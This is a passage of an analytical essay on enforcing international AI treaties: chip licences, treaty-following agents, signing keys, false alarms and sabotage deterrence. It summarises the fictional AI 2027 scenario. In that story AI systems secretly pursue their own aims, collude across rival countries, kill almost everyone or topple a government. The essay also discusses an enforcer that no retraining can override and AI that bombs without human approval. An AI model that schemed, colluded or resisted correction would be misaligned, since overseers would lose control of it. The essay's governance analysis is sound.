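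The verdict-only inspector would help most where a government has legitimate secrets near the place others want to inspect. Iran fears that an accurate report on its surviving uranium would guide the next air strikes. A machine that confirmed the full stock was present and sealed, without revealing its location, might reduce this danger. But Iran's enemies would still learn that the uranium had survived, and Iran would first have to let someone bring in the machine and its sensors.

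North Korea would have gained little from such an arrangement in 1993. It was probably hiding how much plutonium it had made, which was what the inspectors wanted to find out, and no technology can both keep a breach confidential and report it. Better evidence would not have made it easier for the Security Council to act in 1993 or 2003 either. The Council already knew of the breaches, and its members worried mainly about a war in Korea and Chinese opposition to sanctions.

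Governments can also stop inspections for reasons unrelated to inspection. Russia halted American inspections under New START, a treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that President Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. Better monitoring technology would not have removed that reason.

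The proposals for checking compute mostly leave enforcement unsettled, and enforcement is where the Security Council's difficulties began. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what should follow a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors with doubtful evidence should first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and then perhaps demand that a data centre pause its work. For a serious breach they list sanctions, export controls and attacks, but they leave open which organisation would make these decisions. The United States and China would have to choose one, and each would have the same reasons as before to insist on a veto.

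Better verification could give governments a new reason to hold back. After 1921, League members could avoid enforcement by declining to find a breach. A quick public verdict from an inspector that everyone had agreed to trust would remove that option. A government that wants to be able to overlook an ally's violation may therefore prefer an inspector whose findings it can still dispute.

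## Whether automatic enforcement removes states' reasons

Enforcement is automatic when the penalty for a breach follows without a new political decision. The League's promise of immediate trade sanctions, the snapback of UN sanctions, and the European Union's daily fine on Hungary have all come close to this. Only the fine has been hard to evade, because the European Commission deducts it from money it already holds.

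Some researchers think AI chips, or AI systems themselves, could give an enforcer similar leverage over governments. No treaty uses any of their designs yet.

### Chips that need a licence

In 2025 a British government research agency, ARIA, commissioned three papers on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the basic design, which adds a second processor to each AI chip to check what the chip is doing. A sealed case protects both, and tampering with it disables the device. One reason for building the checks into the hardware, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), is that there may be no organisation that every government would trust to look so deeply into its AI programme.

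Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe two ways of using such chips in a treaty. The first is a common set of rules inside every chip. For example, a chip might be unable to train a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests. The states that hold signing keys would change the rules by digitally signing an update. Each update would expire after a set time, such as three months, and a chip without a valid one would lock.

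The second is an operating licence that governments sign and renew for particular chips. They could use it to stop one country's machines, including any the country claims to have lost.

Suppose Varland tries to train a model that a treaty bans. Its chips will not run the program, so nobody has to call a meeting or send troops. But the chips cannot detect a nerve agent factory inside a pesticide plant. To punish Varland for the factory, other governments would have to make a political decision not to renew the licence its chips need. Like snapback, the licence only changes the default, so the chips stop unless other governments renew it.

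Chips would also miss many harmful uses of AI, because the harm often depends on how people use the result of a computation. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could detect whether the drone it controls is dropping parcels or bombs.

### AI agents bound to obey a treaty

An AI agent is a system that can carry out a long task on its own from an instruction in ordinary language. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes that governments deploy agents that follow orders unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, the agent would reason about the treaty's terms to decide whether the action was lawful. Governments could then worry less about intrusive monitoring and about rivals whose agents look for loopholes.

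If a minister in Varland ordered such agents to attack a neighbour's power grid in breach of the treaty, the agents would refuse. The minister could still give the job to human hackers, or to an AI system without the restriction. Other governments would therefore need to know that Varland had no such system. The restriction would matter more as governments came to rely on AI agents for most of their work. Maas and Olasunkanmi deal only with agents that states deploy, and leave private companies' agents for later.

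### An enforcer that both sides build

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, describes a more radical idea. The United States and China, which already have AI systems far more capable than people, jointly build another called Consensus-1. In one of the scenario's two endings, its first duty is to enforce their treaty, and no later order or retraining can override that duty. Both countries replace their old chips, at the same pace, with new ones that run only Consensus-1.

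The gradual replacement is meant to make betrayal dangerous. A country that reneges when 30 per cent of its infrastructure runs the new system has to fight that 30 per cent as well as its rival. Neither government needs to find every hidden chip, because the new system would help search for them.

Both endings go badly for at least one government. In one, the two countries' AI systems secretly have aims of their own, Consensus-1 inherits them, and it kills almost everyone. In the other, only the Chinese system is disloyal. It makes a secret bargain with the American one, and China's government falls in 2030. The AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a forecast and does not recommend either path. The scenario is fiction and proves nothing, but it shows a weakness in the idea. The governments have to rely on AI systems to design and check an enforcer that people cannot fully understand.

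### What automatic penalties would change

In the earlier inequality, *p* × *C* > *G*, *C* was the harm Varland expected after discovery, which depended on how likely other governments were to act. Let *q* be that likelihood, and let *C* now be the harm if they do act. Varland then compares its gain, *G*, with *p* × *q* × *C*.

Suppose *G* is 5, *p* is 0.9 and *C* is 10. If Varland thinks other governments will act only one time in five, *q* is 0.2 and it expects to lose 0.9 × 0.2 × 10, or 1.8. That is less than *G*, so it cheats. If the penalty is automatic, *q* is close to 1, the expected loss is about 9, and Varland keeps the treaty. Better detection could not have stopped Varland from cheating, since *p* was already high.

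Automatic penalties could also help governments make promises about the distant future. The essay *Law-Following AI 3* gives the example of two leading countries that agree to share the profits of advanced AI instead of racing each other. Whichever country came out ahead would later have little reason to pay. If its own AI systems were bound to honour the deal, the other country would have more reason to trust it at the start.

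No one would have to raise an army either, and no permanent member could veto the response once its ally was in trouble. Refusing to recognise the penalty would also have less effect than it had on snapback, because a locked chip would stay locked even if Russia disputed the legal basis for locking it.

### Three states with keys

States that want to keep a veto can still build one into the rules for signing. Suppose the United States, China and India each hold one key. Each country's chips run on a separate three-month licence, and a country may sign its own.

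| Question | All three must sign | Any two must sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop China's chips? | The United States alone, or India alone | The United States and India together |
| Can China strike back at the countries that stop it? | Yes, by refusing to sign their licences | No, because they can sign for each other |
| Who can punish a Chinese breach if India protects China? | The United States | Nobody |
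| Who can punish China on a false charge? | Either of the others | Only both of the others together |

If all three must sign, an ally cannot shield an offender, which would remove one of the Security Council's main weaknesses. But each country can also threaten the other two over any issue, such as a trade dispute. If India had few AI chips, it could make such threats more freely, because it would lose little when the others retaliated.

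If two of the three signatures are enough, no country can block the system alone. But two countries can still act together against the third, which cannot retaliate. A country that breaks the treaty is also safe as long as it has one friend, because the two of them can withhold their signatures, which restores the protector's veto.

Ordinary mishaps can also make a licence lapse. Suppose each government fails to sign one time in a hundred, because of an election, a quarrel or a lost key, and these failures are independent. Over ten years and forty renewals, the chance that a given country's licence lapses at least once is about 70 per cent if all three must sign (1 − 0.99¹²⁰), but about 1 per cent if two signatures are enough.

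Aarne and Petrie also consider a licence that needs a signature from only one of the major states, to prevent abuse. This would closely resemble the Security Council's veto, because each key-holder could license itself forever, and Varland, which has no key, would lose its chips only if all three refused to sign.

For the common rules inside the chips, they prefer a system in which all key-holders must approve a new rule, but a majority can extend the old ones if the key-holders disagree. A majority that could write new rules might, for example, slow down a type of chip that mainly one rival used, so major states would probably insist on a veto over changes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also chose unanimity for its draft treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty's Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and would act by consensus.

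### Deciding what counts as a breach

Governments that want automatic penalties have to settle in advance many questions that diplomats usually leave vague. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes this objection to Plan A, an American–Chinese deal that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed in July 2026. The two countries would still have to trust the initial declarations of computing power, the rules for classifying it, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes.

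The permanent members argued in 1947 over whether "facilities" included bases. Treaty-following agents would constantly meet similarly ambiguous words. Under the proposal for these agents, they could apply the ordinary international rules for interpreting treaties, or a special tribunal could settle doubtful cases. *Mind The Gap* (2026) points to a technical gap in the proposal, which assumes that an AI system can reflect on a legal question and reach a decision. Models have become much better at legal reasoning, but even experienced judges often disagree about treaties. If Varland's agents and its neighbour's agents read a clause differently, both could follow the treaty faithfully and still accuse each other of breaking it.

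A tribunal would help, but governments would have to appoint its members, and one of them could block appointments as the United States did at the WTO.

False alarms are a more serious difficulty. Suppose a detector checks Varland every month and wrongly reports a breach once in 200 checks. The chance of at least one false report in ten years is about 45 per cent (1 − 0.995¹²⁰). Governments that received the report could ask Varland to explain, whereas an automatic system would already have shut down its data centres. The treaty could require two independent detectors to agree, which would cut the ten-year chance of a false penalty to about 0.3 per cent. But if each detector catches 90 per cent of real breaches, both would catch the same breach only 81 per cent of the time, so more breaches would go unpunished.

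In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported American missiles because of sunlight on clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. An automatic response would have left him no time to do so.

### Whether a leading country would join

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a country would keep an agreement to limit AI. They set the value of the agreement at 1. Let *W* be the value of winning an AI race, *r* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for everyone, and *w* the chance that the first country to break the agreement wins. Losing the race counts as 0, the same as a catastrophe. Keeping the agreement is better if

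*W* × (1 − *r*) × *w* < 1.

If *W* is 1.5 and *r* is 10 per cent, a country keeps the agreement unless it thinks it has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning by breaking it. If winning is worth 2 instead, the threshold falls to 56 per cent.

The same inequality applies to joining. A country that expects to win with 80 per cent probability gets 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, from staying out, so it does not join. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, or if the weaker country offered it better terms. This fits the American position at the UN in 2026. The model probably makes agreement look too easy, because most governments would rather lose a race to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, so racing frightens them less than the model assumes.

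Aarne and Petrie also think that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable than their own more ambitious design, which puts the rules inside the chips. If one country secretly learned how to unlock its chips, its rivals' chips would stay locked while it raced ahead, which raises *w*. Under a treaty that relied on verification alone, the rivals could respond as soon as they discovered the breach. Rules inside the chips would have the advantage if a breach lasting only a few hours could decide the race, which Aarne and Petrie did not consider very plausible in 2025.

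A country with a secret way to unlock its own chips could do even more damage if it also held a signing key, because it could refuse to sign the next update and let everyone else's chips lock. Even the suspicion that a country could do this might keep governments from joining. Rival countries could each design one of two processors in every device and require the results to match, but they would still need to trust the case that holds both processors.

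### Lock-in and the designers' replies

An enforcer that nobody can stop might also outlast the reasons for creating it. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines how artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do the mental work people do, would affect the stability of institutions. Human institutions change partly because people die and their successors want different things. AI systems could store their goals exactly, keep copies in many places and correct any copy that changed. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by such systems and let it defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years.

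This stability might prevent wars, but it would also preserve the founders' mistakes and privileges. The countries that won permanent seats on the Security Council in 1945 still have them, although only the Charter's amendment rule protects those seats. An enforcer controlling most of the world's chips would be much harder to reform than the Council. Fearon's argument about hard bargaining applies especially strongly to a settlement that may be permanent.

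Designers of automatic enforcement have several replies. Shared keys prevent any one government from controlling the system, though the example above shows that they create other ways to coerce. Expiry dates force governments to review the rules, but also regularly give someone a chance to refuse to sign.

Penalties could be lighter than a complete shutdown. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip with expired rules might fall back on a restrictive basic set. Small groups of chips could then run any program, and models the authorities had already approved as safe could keep working, so a hospital would not lose its AI system because of a quarrel between governments. This would reduce the harm from false alarms, but it would also weaken justified penalties. The fallback would also be very hard to build into early versions of the chips.

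A treaty could also let members leave. Under the chip scheme, a country able to make its own chips could start producing unlocked ones. This would take time, giving the other members warning, and no country had a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips in 2025. Countries without chip factories would in practice be unable to leave. A formal right to leave on a few months' notice would be fairer to them, but North Korea used such a right when it wanted nuclear weapons.

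Each of these safeguards makes joining safer by letting governments decide something later, which also restores some of the political discretion that automatic enforcement was supposed to remove.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could restrain one another without a common body, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by cyberattack at first and by bombing data centres if that failed. To make this less dangerous, governments would tell each other how they might escalate, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

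Each government would detect the breach, judge it, choose a response, carry it out and bear the consequences. Because none would have to delegate anything, most objections to an international enforcer would disappear. But Varland could not credibly threaten an American data centre, and a government looking for an excuse to attack could exaggerate its evidence. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* calls the result a "profoundly uneasy balance" that might escalate into war. Aarne and Petrie describe licences that each bloc can withhold from the others as a less dangerous version of the same idea. A bloc that withheld a licence by mistake could restore it, which is not possible after a mistaken bombing.

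Plan A combines licences with the threat of destruction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, America and China would move almost all their AI chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a July 2026 critique, describes the penalties. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. The chips would need regular coded messages from the rival country to keep running. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop the messages and destroy the data centres.

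Forethought doubts that the injured country would carry out the punishment. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China could expect to lose its own, whereas both countries would keep theirs if China did nothing. In nuclear deterrence the fear of retaliation discourages a first strike, but here it would discourage the punishment. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent the United States from rebuilding quickly. By then these might make up most of the physical economy, and companies would lobby hard against destroying them.

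The plan would also make the consequences of failure worse. It pauses improvements in AI software but lets the stock of chips grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make AI improve itself about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the race would therefore run about 25 times as fast (5²) as it would have without the deal. If it collapsed in 2040, the race would run about 600 times as fast (5⁴ = 625).

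A third power would complicate enforcement further. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then depend on China to punish a European breach, and could do little if China and Europe broke the deal together.

Forethought suggests one possible remedy, which is to program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat much more credible. But both governments would first have to let a machine attack their most valuable industry, and no one could call off the bombing if the alarm was false.
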